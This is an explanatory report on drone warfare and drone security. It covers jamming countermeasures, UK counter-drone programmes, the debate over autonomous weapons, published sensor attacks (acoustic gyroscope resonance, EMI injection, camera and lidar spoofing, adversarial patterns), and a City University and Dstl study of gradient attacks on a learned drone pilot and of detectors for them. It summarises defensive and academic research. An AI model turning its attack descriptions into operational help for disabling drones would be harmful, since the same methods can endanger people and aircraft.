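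The cable adds weight, can snag or break, and limits how far the drone can go. The Kyiv Independent reports that the price of a 50-kilometre spool rose from around $300 to around $2,500, while a complete radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. Russia and Ukraine both import most of their cable from China, often from the same suppliers, and Russia depends on it more.

Although the fibre protects the link, Watling reports that both sides can detect and strike the pilots of fibre-optic drones. A pilot has to stay in one place while flying, and attacks on pilots have pushed them farther from the front. By 2025 most successful FPV attacks took place within 3 kilometres of Ukraine's forward positions.

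### Onboard target recognition

The fourth way to counter jamming is to let the drone finish the attack by itself. In the simplest version, known as pixel lock, the pilot marks a target on the screen. Software then follows that part of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone towards the target, even if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. More advanced software recognises types of object, such as tanks, and can find a target again after losing sight of it.

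Kaushal and Cranny-Evans report that by the end of 2023 Russia had begun to use automatic guidance for the last part of the Lancet's flight. An experienced Ukrainian commander told Watling that pixel lock, a form of automatic guidance, caused "a massive reduction in effectiveness" against most targets, and that pilots would not use it while they still had video. It worked better against air defence systems, other drones and jammer antennas, all of which have regular outlines.

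This finding comes from interviews and does not include hit rates for attacks with and without pixel lock. It also compares automatic guidance with a pilot who has a working link. When jamming has cut the link, even a mediocre tracker may be better than nothing. Software that performed poorly in August 2025 may also have improved since.

Drones that recognise targets themselves are vulnerable through their cameras rather than their radio links. Watling and Bronk expect smoke to work well even against future drones that select targets automatically, provided troops get enough warning to release it. Hot smoke can also block infrared cameras. An adversary may also try to deceive the recognition software with misleading images. If the radio link is lost, the pilot cannot correct a mistake or call off the attack.

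### Project VANAHEIM

Watling and Bronk argue that jamming is still worth doing, even though drones can overcome it in many ways. It forces an enemy to buy more sophisticated drones, and therefore probably fewer of them. That leaves fewer to shoot down, and an expensive radio doesn't protect a drone from gunfire. In October 2024, they judged that the British Army had no organised counter-drone capability. They recommended giving every platoon the means to detect and jam drones, with more specialised equipment in larger units.

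The Army has since tested a range of equipment in Project VANAHEIM, which it runs with the United States. Dstl's *Developing drone technology for future warfare* describes a series of experiments in which light infantry units try out counter-drone systems in realistic conditions. Thirteen companies took part in tests in Germany and Poland in the summer of 2025. Dstl planned another round in Lithuania for the summer of 2026, as part of an American project called FLYTRAP.

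Giving the equipment to ordinary infantry is sensible, because a system that works for its manufacturer's engineers may be too heavy or complicated for soldiers with other jobs to do. The Army wants the results to guide its tactics and training as well as its purchases. Dstl calls the evidence valuable but does not publish any of it, so there are no public figures for how many drones a system detected or stopped, how many false alarms it gave, or how it performed against drones that hop between frequencies or use a cable. The experience in Ukraine suggests that it is also important to measure how much each jammer interferes with the unit's own radios and drones.

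### ANVIL

ANVIL is a computer-vision system from Dstl and the Army that helps drones find and identify targets during search and reconnaissance. Dstl calls it the first such development led by soldiers. It works with a ground control station called FALLING INSTRUMENTS. Users can adapt ANVIL to new targets or changed conditions within 24 hours.

That speed could be useful in a war where crews change the appearance of their vehicles, for instance by covering them with netting or metal cages. A recognition network trained on pictures of uncovered tanks may miss a tank under a cage. Soldiers who can retrain the network with new pictures do not have to wait months for a software release. But a day leaves little time to check whether learning the new target has made the network worse at recognising others, or whether somebody has tampered with the pictures.

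Dstl says that ANVIL saves operators time and mental effort, and that three Army units are receiving it to become familiar with the technology. It also describes the system as a critical step towards British drone swarms. Dstl gives no detection rate, number of false alarms or results under jamming, and does not specify whether the recognition software runs on the drone or on the ground. The software's location greatly affects its resistance to jamming, because a jammer that cuts the drone's video would stop recognition on the ground, while software on the drone could keep working.

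### Radio-frequency directed energy

Unlike a jammer, a radio-frequency directed-energy weapon can stop a drone that is controlled through a cable or flies by itself, because it attacks the electronics directly. Its intense beam of radio waves induces unwanted currents in the drone's wiring and circuits, which can disrupt the flight computer or damage components.

In April 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced that soldiers at a range in Wales had used a British demonstrator weapon, developed by a group of companies led by Thales, to bring down two swarms of drones in a single engagement. The weapon had defeated more than 100 drones across all its trials. The ministry said it could reach targets up to 1 kilometre away and cost an estimated 10 pence a shot.

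The low cost matters because an air-defence missile can cost far more than the drone it destroys, and the wide beam can affect several drones at once. The ministry did not say how many attempts had failed, so the total of 100 does not give a success rate. It also did not publish how well the weapon works against drones with shielded electronics.

The weapon's range is also short. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 1 kilometre in 36 seconds, and the operators have to detect and identify it in time. Like a jamming signal, the beam weakens with the square of the distance, and it can affect friendly electronics in its path. Watling and Bronk recommended directed-energy weapons for brigades, mainly to stop reconnaissance drones at medium altitude. These drones can fly more than 1 kilometre up, so stopping them would probably require a longer-range weapon than the one in the Welsh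 trials.

### The dispute over autonomy

Removing the operator would make an attack harder to jam, and fewer pilots would have to work within reach of units like Rubicon. A force could also attack more often because, according to Watling, Ukrainian drone operators can see far more targets than they can hit.

The campaign group Drone Wars UK opposes this development and asks its supporters to lobby their MPs against "killer robots". Its *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) reports that the government's four-year defence plan includes £5 billion for military drones and more than £5 billion for military AI. Opponents of autonomous weapons commonly argue that software cannot be trusted to tell a soldier from a civilian or to recognise when someone is surrendering, and that it is unclear who would be responsible for a wrongful killing. Jamming makes these objections more serious because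 it can prevent a person from stopping an attack that is going wrong.

The Ministry of Defence says that humans keep control. Its 2022 policy on AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon as it operates or setting limits on it beforehand, such as where it may fly and what it may attack.

These two kinds of control lead to different results under jamming. If a person must be able to intervene until the end, a drone that loses its link must abandon the attack, and the enemy can protect itself with a jammer. If limits set before take-off are enough, the drone can continue with nobody watching. The ministry's policy allows either. Drone Wars UK titled its assessment of the policy "Fine Words, Few Assurances".

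Much of the disagreement is about how far autonomy should go. Few people object to a drone that flies home by itself after losing its link. Pixel lock is more contentious, although a person still chooses the target shortly before the strike. People object most to a drone that searches an area and decides for itself what to attack. Jamming alone is a weaker argument for this kind of drone, since a pilot can often choose the target before the drone gets close to the jammer. The argument is stronger if jamming covers the whole route or the target is likely to move.

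The practical case for removing the operator also depends on how well the software performs. Matlack and Gill, who studied what European armed forces could learn from Ukraine's drone training, cite an estimate that up to 80% of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability. The estimate is consistent with what Ukrainian operators say about pixel lock, but it describes missions with today's drones, which manufacturers designed for pilots, so it does not set a limit on what autonomous drones could eventually do.

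Some ways of dealing with jamming keep a person in charge. Artillery still works when jamming stops drones from flying, and RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* warns against relying too heavily on drones when Russia is putting so much effort into countering them. Controlling a drone through a fibre-optic cable avoids jamming and lets the pilot see the target and turn away until the last moment, which also addresses the main objection to autonomy. However, at $2,500 a spool, the cable may cost more than onboard recognition software, which a manufacturer can copy to every drone.

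## Sound, light and electromagnetic interference with onboard sensors

A drone that flies without satellites or a radio link relies entirely on its own sensors, which an adversary can also disturb. Most sensors measure a quantity indirectly. A gyroscope, for example, detects rotation from the movement of a tiny mass, but sound can also move that mass. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* uses the term "out-of-band" for attacks that exploit a sensor's unintended sensitivity to sound, light or radio waves. An adversary can also deceive a camera or lidar with light, which these sensors are designed to measure.

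### How sound makes a drone crash

The gyroscope in a small drone is a chip containing a mass on springs that weighs a few millionths of a gram. An electrical signal keeps the mass vibrating in one direction. When the drone turns, the Coriolis force pushes the mass sideways with a strength of 2mωv, where m is the mass, v its speed and ω the rate of rotation. The springs push back with a force kx, where k is their stiffness and x is the sideways displacement. The chip measures x electrically and works out the rotation:

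ω = kx / 2mv

This is correct only if rotation alone has moved the mass. Sound also shakes the chip, usually far too weakly to matter. But at the mass's resonant frequency, each push adds to the last, like well-timed pushes on a swing, and the vibration builds up. The chip then reports a rapid back-and-forth rotation even if the drone is still.

*Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (Son, Shin and colleagues, 2015) describes how a team at KAIST, a South Korean university, played single tones to 15 types of gyroscope from four manufacturers. Seven types responded, and in the worst case the readings became 31 times as scattered. Some of the other eight may also be vulnerable. The data sheets for five of them list a resonance that the team did not find, perhaps because the steps between its test tones were too wide.

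The team then built two drones with different vulnerable gyroscopes and attached a small speaker to each, 10 centimetres from the gyroscope. One drone lost control and crashed in all 20 trials, while the other kept flying normally. The sound disturbed all three axes of the first drone's gyroscope but only the vertical axis of the second's. That axis gives the heading, which the second drone also measured with a compass.

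The false gyroscope readings reached the motors through the flight controller's correction formula. One term in the formula opposes the current rotation, and another opposes any change in rotation since earlier readings. If a drone is hovering level and the false reading jumps from −50 to +50 degrees per second, the first term corrects for a rotation of 50 and the second for a change of 100, though the drone has not moved. Both corrections reverse a moment later, when the reading swings back. The software did not check or filter the readings, and the motor commands swung between their highest and lowest permitted values. In a recorded test, the drone dropped as soon as the sound began and climbed normally again when it stopped, so the sound had not damaged the gyroscope.

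An adversary cannot normally attach a speaker to someone else's drone, and Son and colleagues calculated that the speaker they tested would have worked only within about 17 centimetres. They estimated that a far more powerful source could reach tens of metres, but they did not test one, and the estimate ignores the difficulty of aiming at a moving drone. A closed casing would also help protect the gyroscope. The iPhone 5S used one of the vulnerable gyroscopes, but the team expected the phone to be immune because its case fits tightly.

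### Recovering the true reading

Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Un-Rocking Drones*, wanted a drone to be able to finish its mission during such an attack. They described the disturbed gyroscope's output as

reading = true rotation + A cos(2πFt + φ)

where A is the strength of the disturbance, F is how often it repeats and φ is its starting point. When they fed readings like this to the PX4 autopilot in a purely software simulation, most of the drones kept hovering. When they ran the autopilot on a real flight control board connected to the simulator, every drone crashed.

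The difference came from timing. The autopilot takes a reading every 4 milliseconds, and the disturbance repeats many times in between. If it completes 20.4 cycles between readings, the readings look like a slower wave that advances by 0.4 of a cycle each time. This wave is still much faster than the drone's real movements, so a filter that removes rapid changes can take most of it out. But on real hardware the intervals vary slightly. If one is 2% too long, the disturbance completes 20.8 cycles, and the reading may be almost opposite to the expected one. Irregular timing therefore turns a regular wave into noise, part of which changes as slowly as the drone's real movements and passes through the filter.

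In simulation, a drone with a disturbed gyroscope crashed when timing varied by more than 80 microseconds. With a disturbed accelerometer, 6 microseconds was enough. The team measured a typical variation of 103 microseconds on a commercial drone. It then added artificial disturbances to the software of a real hovering drone, which kept flying when the timing was regular and crashed when it was not. This counts against an earlier proposal to take readings at random moments, because random timing makes it easier for an adversary to crash the drone, even though it makes a chosen false reading harder to produce.

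To remove the noise, Jeong and colleagues used a denoising autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a noisy sequence into fewer numbers and reconstructs a clean one from them. It learned from pairs of disturbed and true readings collected in simulated flights, and worked on about one second of data at a time. These are its results on one axis:

| Test | Typical error before | Typical error after |
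|---|---|---|
| Gyroscope, simulated flight | 2.83 rad/s | 0.01 rad/s |
| Gyroscope, real flight with real sound | 0.71 rad/s | 0.04 rad/s |
| Accelerometer, simulated flight | 56.6 m/s² | 0.3 m/s² |
| Accelerometer, recorded flight with simulated disturbance | 56.6 m/s² | 4.1 m/s² |

The network did less well on accelerometer data from a real flight, but the remaining error was far below the roughly 35 m/s² that made simulated drones crash. For the test with real sound, the drone carried two gyroscopes with different resonances. It flew using the one that the sound didn't disturb, which also gave the researchers the true rotation for comparison.

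Correcting readings during the flight was harder. In simulations with the real control board, drones with corrected accelerometer readings visited every point on their route, but drones with corrected gyroscope readings crashed. Accelerometer readings can be up to 2.8 seconds late, but gyroscope readings have to arrive within 24 milliseconds, and sending the data between the board and a separate computer alone took 30. Delaying healthy gyroscope readings by 30 milliseconds produced similar fluctuations, which confirmed the cause. A fast enough computer on the drone might solve the problem, but the team did not test one, so the method has not yet prevented the failure that Son and colleagues demonstrated.

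### Interference with the wiring

A sound attack has to be tuned to the particular gyroscope, and even cheap plastic can block the sound. *Paralyzing Drones via EMI Signal Injection on Sensory Communication Channels* (Jang, Cho and colleagues, 2023) instead describes using radio waves to disrupt the connection between the sensors and the flight controller. The sensors send their readings as high and low voltages that stand for ones and zeros. Wires and metal tracks on the circuit board act as unintended antennas, so radio waves add voltage to the signal. If the added voltage is large enough, the controller may read a one as a zero or lose its place in the message. In a 16-bit reading, a single wrong digit changes the value by between 1 and 32,768, depending on its position.

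Several sensors can share this connection. In the team's tests the gyroscope, accelerometer, magnetometer and barometer all gave wrong readings together, so the drone could not use one to replace another. Susceptibility to a given signal depended mainly on the control board, whichever sensor the team connected to it.

The researchers tested a small drone on a frame that let it tilt but not fall, with the transmitter up to 2.4 metres away. Some of its motors stopped and it lost its balance. In a separate measurement, the motor commands went wrong within 0.025 seconds of the sensor readings doing so. In simulation, a drone hovering at 5.61 metres hit the ground within 1.07 seconds. Free fall from that height takes just as long (√(2 × 5.61 / 9.81) = 1.07), so the motors were doing practically nothing to hold the drone up.

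It is not clear how well this would work against a commercial drone in flight. Two control boards more advanced than the small hobby board needed 47 and 98 times as much power. The team's note *Restrictions on EMI attacks on commercial drones* explains that radio regulations confined the stronger tests to a shielded chamber, which blocked GPS signals. One drone could not hover without GPS, and the other needed at least 15 metres of height. The researchers therefore tested the boards and calculated what a long-range attack would require.

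### Radio interference with cameras

A camera sensor turns light into electrical charge, and radio waves can add to that charge. Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021), in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, demonstrated this at the University of Oxford. CCD sensors are an older design that survives in some military and scientific cameras and in cheap drones. They move the charge from every pixel along a shared path to a single amplifier, so the brightness of a pixel becomes

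Y = α(C + E)

where α is the amplification, C is the charge produced by light and E is the charge added by radio waves. The pixels reach the amplifier one at a time, so a signal that changes at the same rate can brighten individual pixels. In one test, the researchers made a conference banner appear in the picture, and Google's image-recognition software read the text on it correctly.

An adversary would have limited control over the image. The signal can make pixels brighter but not darker, and an adversary who cannot see the camera's output cannot choose where the pattern will appear. The camera was inside a shielded box a few centimetres from the antenna, and the effect disappeared beyond 50 centimetres, though a stronger transmitter would reach farther.

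The Oxford team found no such effect on two cameras with CMOS sensors, the type in most modern devices. A CMOS sensor measures the charge at each pixel, which leaves less opportunity for interference. But the picture still travels along a cable to a processor. In *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) disturbed that cable and produced noisy dots and coloured strips. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) also describes rainbow-like strips in CMOS pictures, and reports that the processing that normally cleans up an image does not remove such interference.

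Zhang and colleagues propose a defence that needs no new hardware. Many sensors have covered pixels that the camera uses to measure its own electrical noise. The scene cannot affect these pixels, so unexpected brightness in them points to interference. If an attack has a 90% chance of escaping notice in each row, and the rows are independent, its chance of escaping notice in all 50 rows is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if each row has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of undisturbed pictures with 50 rows would set off the alarm, so the threshold has to allow for the number of rows.

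In laboratory tests with the antenna no more than 20 centimetres away, the method's lowest equal error rate was 2.7%, meaning that it missed 2.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.7% of normal pictures. At 30 pictures a second, that would mean a false alarm about every 1.2 seconds, so a drone should probably wait for several alarms in a row before reacting.

### Dazzling cameras and deceiving lidar

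The crudest attack on a camera is to shine a bright light at it. The pixels fill with charge and the detail disappears. Köhler and colleagues call a laser a cheap and effective way to make a vehicle's driver-assistance camera useless, and the AUKUS partners (Australia, Britain and the United States) have included a laser attack in a field trial. Simple software can detect dazzling because the picture suddenly becomes overexposed, but this does not restore the lost detail.

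A flickering light is harder to notice. Most CMOS cameras have a rolling shutter, which captures a picture row by row, so a light that switches on and off during a single picture brightens some rows and not others. *They See Me Rollin'* (2021) produced such stripes on two real cameras, then tested their effect on recognition software using two collections of recorded video. The stripes could hide up to 75% of the objects from one program. A global shutter, which exposes every pixel at once, prevents the stripes. All CCD sensors have one, but replacing a CMOS camera with a CCD would make the drone more vulnerable to the radio interference that Köhler and colleagues found.

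A false pulse of light can deceive a lidar, which calculates distance as

d = ct / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time until the echo returns. An echo from a wall 30 metres away takes 200 nanoseconds. If a false pulse reaches the receiver after only 67 nanoseconds, the lidar reports something 10 metres away, and the drone may brake or swerve to avoid it. Strong light can also swamp the receiver and hide a real obstacle, which is more dangerous.

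Creating a convincing false object requires many such pulses, all correctly timed and aimed at a small moving receiver. A lidar that randomly varies the timing of its own pulses makes this harder, because the attacker cannot predict when an echo is due. Checking lidar data against camera images also helps, unless fog or darkness prevents the camera from seeing. Jang and colleagues note that only a limited number of commercial drones rely on maps built from such sensors, so for now the attack matters more for the most autonomous ones.

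### Misleading patterns and why they weaken outdoors

An adversary can also change the scene instead of interfering with the sensor. Recognition software scores each type of object it can identify, and a computer can search for a pattern that raises the score of a wrong answer. An attacker might print the pattern and fix it to a vehicle, or project it onto a wall. In a purely digital attack, like the changes to a drone's depth images that City University researchers and Dstl studied, the attacker controls every pixel exactly. The attacker has less control over a physical pattern because the air and the camera can alter it before it reaches the software.

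A drone's camera captures less detail from farther away. If the camera has a picture 1,920 pixels wide and a 90-degree field of view, a printed pattern half a metre across and facing the camera covers 48 pixels at 10 metres but only about 10 at 50 metres, too few to show fine detail. The pattern also looks half as wide when seen from 60 degrees off head-on, and movement blurs it further. A drone flying past at 15 metres per second moves 7.5 centimetres during an exposure of 1/200 of a second, which smears any smaller detail.

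Ambient light matters most for projections. A projector that adds 500 lux to a wall provides most of the light on it in a dim room lit at 100 lux. On a wall in direct sunlight, at around 100,000 lux, the same projector raises the brightness by 0.5%.

Attackers can prepare for these changes by testing a pattern under many simulated conditions and keeping the one that works best on average:

choose p to maximise E[error(t(p))]

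Here p is the pattern, t is a random combination of distance, angle, lighting and blur, and E is the average over many such combinations. As a result, the pattern usually has to be larger and bolder, so people are more likely to notice it. The simulation may also leave out something important, such as rain on the lens.

Seeing an object repeatedly helps the defender. If a pattern fools the software in 60% of pictures, and each picture is independent, it will fool the software in all ten of ten pictures only 0.6% of the time. Successive pictures from a drone look much alike, so the real benefit is smaller. Even an attack that usually fails outdoors can bring down a drone if it makes the software miss one cable at the wrong moment. Defences tested on stored images can also work less well outdoors, where glare, shadows and dirt may look like an attack.

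### Checking readings against the physics of flight

Some false readings describe movements that the drone could not have made. The greatest possible angular acceleration is

α = τ / I

where τ is the strongest turning force the motors can produce and I is the moment of inertia, which measures how hard the drone is to turn. Suppose that τ is 0.5 newton-metres and I is 0.01 kilogram-metres squared. The rotation rate can then change by at most 50 radians per second every second, or 0.2 between readings 4 milliseconds apart. If the gyroscope reading jumps from −2 to +2 radians per second in that time, either something has hit the drone or the reading is false.

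More sensitive detectors use the motor commands to predict how the drone should move, and keep a running total of the differences:

new total = max(0, old total + |measured − predicted| − b)

The allowance b covers ordinary errors, and the alarm sounds when the total passes a limit. With b at 0.1 and a limit of 1, a constant error of 0.3 sets off the alarm at the sixth reading. A constant error of 0.09 never sets it off, so a small, steady deception goes undetected, much like a slow drift in satellite position.

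Jang and colleagues argue that such detectors are too slow for their attack, since one needs 80 readings and another takes an extra 0.2 seconds. The delay may not be decisive for a drone high above the ground, which drops only 20 centimetres in 0.2 seconds even in free fall, although it may already be tumbling. A more serious problem is that the drone has no usable sensor left to recover with. A method by Choi and others replaces a disturbed sensor's readings with calculated ones, but it needs a working accelerometer, and interference with the shared wiring makes that unusable too.

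### Comparing the defences

Rout and Kumar (2025), in *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles*, complain that surveys of drone security often fail to match defences to particular attacks. For attacks on sensors, the match looks roughly like this:

| Defence | Cost and weight | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Foam or a casing around the gyroscope | Cheap and light, but traps heat | Very loud sound, radio waves, light |
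| Metal shielding around the electronics | Heavier and dearer than plastic; traps heat; can disturb the compass and radio | Sound, light |
| Second gyroscope with a different resonance | One more chip and the software to switch | Interference with shared wiring |
| Covered pixels in the camera | Already in many sensors; little computing | Dazzling, projections, printed patterns |
| Check against the physics of flight | Software and an accurate model of the drone | Small, steady errors |
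| Network that recovers the true reading | A fast onboard computer | Gyroscope errors, until the delay is shorter |

Shielding may weaken an attack without stopping it. When Son and colleagues put different materials between the speaker and a gyroscope, between 16% and 60% of the disturbance remained, depending on the axis. In their simulation, 37% of the disturbance recorded in flight was enough to drive all the motors between their limits. Aluminium foil around the control board worked well against radio waves in Jang's tests, but sealing a drone's electronics completely would make them overheat.

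A second gyroscope protects against sound only if its resonance is different. The two gyroscopes on Jeong and colleagues' board met this condition, but its accelerometers had similar resonances, and sound disturbed both at once. Adding another kind of sensor can also give an adversary another target. *On Adversarial Attacks In Acoustic Drone Localization* (2025) found that calculated disturbances could also mislead drones that find their position by sound, though a recovery algorithm greatly reduced the effect.

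If a drone has two sensors and their readings disagree, it can detect that something is wrong but cannot tell which sensor is right. With three, it can follow the majority, as long as the attack disturbs only one sensor and they do not all send their readings down the same wire.

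## The City University and Dstl study of attacks on a learned drone pilot

An adversary who gets into a drone's software can change its sensor data directly, without aiming sound or light at the sensors. Thomas Hickling and Nabil Aouf of City, University of London, and Phillippa Spencer of Dstl studied what this could do to a drone steered by a neural network. They trained a simulated quadcopter to cross an obstacle course, altered the images it steered by, and built software to detect the alterations. Their paper, *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, appeared in 2022, and the final version followed in 2023.

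### The simulated pilot

The drone flew in AirSim, a simulator with realistic graphics and physics. Its goal was 20 metres ahead and 5 metres to one side of the centre line. The side changed at random so that the network could not memorise one route. A simulated lidar measured the distance to everything in view, and software turned the measurements into a depth image, in which each pixel's value is a distance.

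The network received the five latest depth images and the distance and bearing of the goal. It used these to set the drone's forward speed and yaw rate, which is how fast the drone turns left or right. The drone could not climb or move sideways.

The researchers trained it with DDPG, the method that Cranfield later used. The drone earned these rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 5 |
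| Passing checkpoint number C out of N | 2(1 + C/N) |
| Crashing | −2 |
| Any other step | Distance gained towards the goal |

For example, passing the third of four checkpoints would earn a reward of 3.5. The reward for each checkpoint was larger than the penalty for a crash, so the scoring probably favoured progress over caution.

To help the drone avoid obstacles, the researchers added an artificial potential field, a set of handwritten formulas that treat the goal as attracting the drone and obstacles as repelling it. The software added the result to the network's own decision. For an obstacle less than 3 metres away, the repulsion changed the yaw rate by an amount proportional to

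1 − tan(θ/2)

where θ is the angle between the drone's heading and the obstacle. The push is strongest when the obstacle is straight ahead. It falls to 59% of that strength at 45 degrees and to zero at 90 degrees.

With this aid, training took 1,500 attempts instead of 1,750. On a separate test course, the drone completed 97% of its flights with the aid and 80% without it.

### Changing the depth images

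The attack used the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and others introduced in 2014:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image and x′ is the altered one. The loss L measures how wrong the network's output is, and its gradient ∇L gives how much L increases or decreases when each pixel changes slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction of that change, so the method shifts each pixel by ε in whichever direction makes the output worse.

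Such small changes can have a large effect because they all push the output in the same direction. Suppose an output is the weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.02 or −0.02. If every pixel changes by 0.1 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel out, and the output typically moves by about 0.2. If every change is chosen to push the output the same way, it moves by 0.1 × 0.02 × 10,000, or 20. A real network often behaves roughly like this sum when the changes are small, although it is more complicated.

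One round of this method did not change the drone's decisions enough when ε was small. The researchers therefore repeated it, recalculating the gradient each time, which strengthened the attack with less visible distortion than a larger ε would have caused. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the steering decision by at least a third. The success rate levelled off at about 61%, however strong they made the attack. (The paper also gives this limit as 68%.)

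### Turning the drone off course

Hickling and colleagues then placed the drone at different distances from an obstacle, with the goal at seven bearings up to 30 degrees to either side. They measured how much the attack changed the yaw rate:

| Distance to obstacle, metres | Change in yaw rate, degrees per second |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | 21–26 |
| 2.5 | 27–32 |
| 2.0 | 53 |
| 1.5 | 62–63 at five bearings, 0 at the other two |
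| 1.0 | 0 |

The effect grew as the drone approached the obstacle because the network was steering more sharply to avoid it, which gave the attack a larger turn to alter. At 1 metre, no attack had any effect. The obstacle filled the whole image at that distance, and the researchers suggest that the attacks failed because the image had no edges to exploit. A drone in flight could still crash, since an attack a moment earlier could leave it too close to the obstacle to turn away.

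A single altered step was not a serious threat, because the drone corrected its course at the next one. If each step lasts 0.1 seconds and the attack changes the yaw rate by 53 degrees per second, the drone is pointing 5 degrees off course after one step. At a distance of 2 metres, this moves the point it is heading for by 19 centimetres. After five altered steps in a row, the drone is 27 degrees off and the point has moved by a metre, which can be enough to make it hit a column it would otherwise have passed.

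### How much the attack reduced completed flights

In the test of whole flights, attacks began at random moments and lasted five steps. Under these attacks, the drone completed the course 35% of the time. The final version of the paper compares this with 97% without an attack.

That comparison exaggerates the effect of the attacks. The researchers had switched off the repulsion from obstacles during the attacked flights, to represent a drone that could no longer identify obstacles. Without the repulsion, the drone completed only 80% of flights even when nobody attacked it, which accounts for 17 points of the fall. The fairer comparison is between 80% and 35%, a fall of 45 points, which is also the figure in an earlier version of the paper.

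An attack might also fail to disable the repulsion, because the formula needs only the distance and bearing of a nearby obstacle. Slight changes to every pixel could confuse the network but still leave a wall recognisably 2 metres away, and the formula would then keep steering the drone away from it. An adversary who could write to the depth image might make larger changes to defeat the formula as well, but these would be easier to notice. Attacked flights with the repulsion switched on would have shown how much protection a simple handwritten rule gives a learned pilot.

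### Explaining a decision with Shapley values

The two detectors look for signs of attack in explanations of the network's decisions. These explanations use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players according to what each contributed. In this study, the players are the network's inputs and the winnings are the yaw rate it outputs.

Take an invented case with two inputs, the depth image and the bearing of the goal. Positive numbers mean a turn to the right:

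| Inputs available | Yaw rate, degrees per second |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Depth image only | 30 |
| Bearing only | −10 |
| Both | 24 |

If the depth image comes first, it adds 30 and the bearing then takes away 6. If the bearing comes first, it takes away 10 and the depth image then adds 34. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, so the depth image gets 32 and the bearing gets −8. The two add up to 24, the network's decision. In this example, the drone is turning right to avoid an obstacle even though its goal is to the left.

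For any number of inputs n, the value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where S is a set of inputs that does not include i, |S| is the number of inputs in it and f is the network's output when it has only those inputs. The sum covers every such set, and the first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Calculating this exactly is impractical for a large network, because even 48 inputs can form about 281 trillion different sets. The researchers used DeepSHAP, an approximation that compares the current input with a sample of typical ones and treats the curved parts of the network's calculation as straight.

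On a normal flight, the explanations made sense. The bearing steered the drone back towards its goal, the depth image steered it away from obstacles, and the distance to the goal hardly affected the steering. Their contributions added up to almost the whole yaw rate. The small constant difference showed that the network tended slightly to turn left, whatever its inputs.

### The two detectors

In a normal depth image, the pixels with the largest Shapley values lie along the edges of obstacles. Hickling and colleagues expected an attack to make these edges less important and the altered pixels more important. Their first detector was a convolutional neural network, which finds patterns in images. Its input was the Shapley values of all 163,840 pixels in the five depth images.

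The second detector used far fewer values. The steering network condenses the depth images into 48 numbers partway through its calculation. The researchers calculated the Shapley values of these numbers and followed them over ten steps with a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information forward from one step to the next.

They tested the detectors on equal numbers of normal and altered states, 1,000 of each. The table also includes a simpler network from a preliminary test:

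| Detector | Correct answers, % | Time to calculate Shapley values, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network reading pixel values | 56 | 13.14 |
| Convolutional network reading pixel values | 80 | 13.33 |
| LSTM following 48 internal values | about 91 | 0.019 |

Guessing would have scored 50%. The difference in speed matters more than that in accuracy, because a detector that takes 13 seconds (elsewhere the paper gives about 21) can make only one or two checks during a flight. With the LSTM, steering, explanation and detection together took less than 0.08 seconds, so the drone could check every step.

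The reason the LSTM was also more accurate is less clear. It may have benefited from following changes over time, but it also trained on 15,000 examples of each kind, while the convolutional network trained on 4,000 states. The convolutional network scored 97% on its training data but only 80% in the final test, which suggests that it had partly memorised its examples. The comparison also lacks a detector that reads the 48 numbers themselves instead of their Shapley values, so it cannot show how much the explanations contributed.

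The accuracy figures may also understate the detectors' usefulness, because every missed alteration counts as a mistake, even if it hardly changed the drone's steering. The researchers suspected that these harmless cases lowered the accuracy of the convolutional network. They pointed out that Lin and others, who reported detection rates above 99%, had left unsuccessful attacks out of their results.

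### False alarms when attacks are rare

Half of the states in the test were altered, but a real drone would probably not be under attack most of the time. An alarm on a real drone would therefore be much less likely to indicate an attack than an alarm in the test.

Suppose that the detector is right 91% of the time for attacked and normal steps alike, and that an adversary attacks one step in 1,000. A million steps then include 1,000 attacked ones, of which the detector catches 910. But it also raises the alarm on 9% of the 999,000 normal steps, which is 89,910 false alarms. Only 910 of the 90,820 alarms, or 1%, are real. The general formula is

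share of alarms that are real = dp / [dp + f(1 − p)]

where p is the proportion of attacked steps, d is the proportion of those that the detector catches and f is the proportion of normal steps that set it off. With d at 91% and f at 9%, it gives:

| Attacked steps | Alarms that are real, % |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 91 |
| 1 in 10 | 53 |
| 1 in 100 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 |

False alarms are a particular problem because the researchers' algorithm stops the drone at each one. If the errors are independent, a drone has only a 2% chance of flying 40 normal steps without a false alarm. An adversary might not need to deceive the steering network, since setting off the detector would halt the drone.

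The drone could wait for three alarms in a row before stopping. If the detector's errors were independent, it would raise three false alarms in a row only 0.07% of the time and still catch 75% of attacks that lasted three steps. If one group of three steps in 1,000 were under attack, about half of the triple alarms would be real. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because each ten-step sequence shares nine steps with the one before, so a mistake is likely to repeat. Waiting also gives the attack more time, and five altered steps were enough to make most flights fail.

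Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few attacks. If one step in 1,000 is attacked, the detector could give a false alarm on only about one normal step in 1,100 for half of its single alarms to be real. Catching 100% of attacks instead of 91%, at the current false alarm rate, would barely raise the share of single alarms that are real from 1%.

### What an attacker would need

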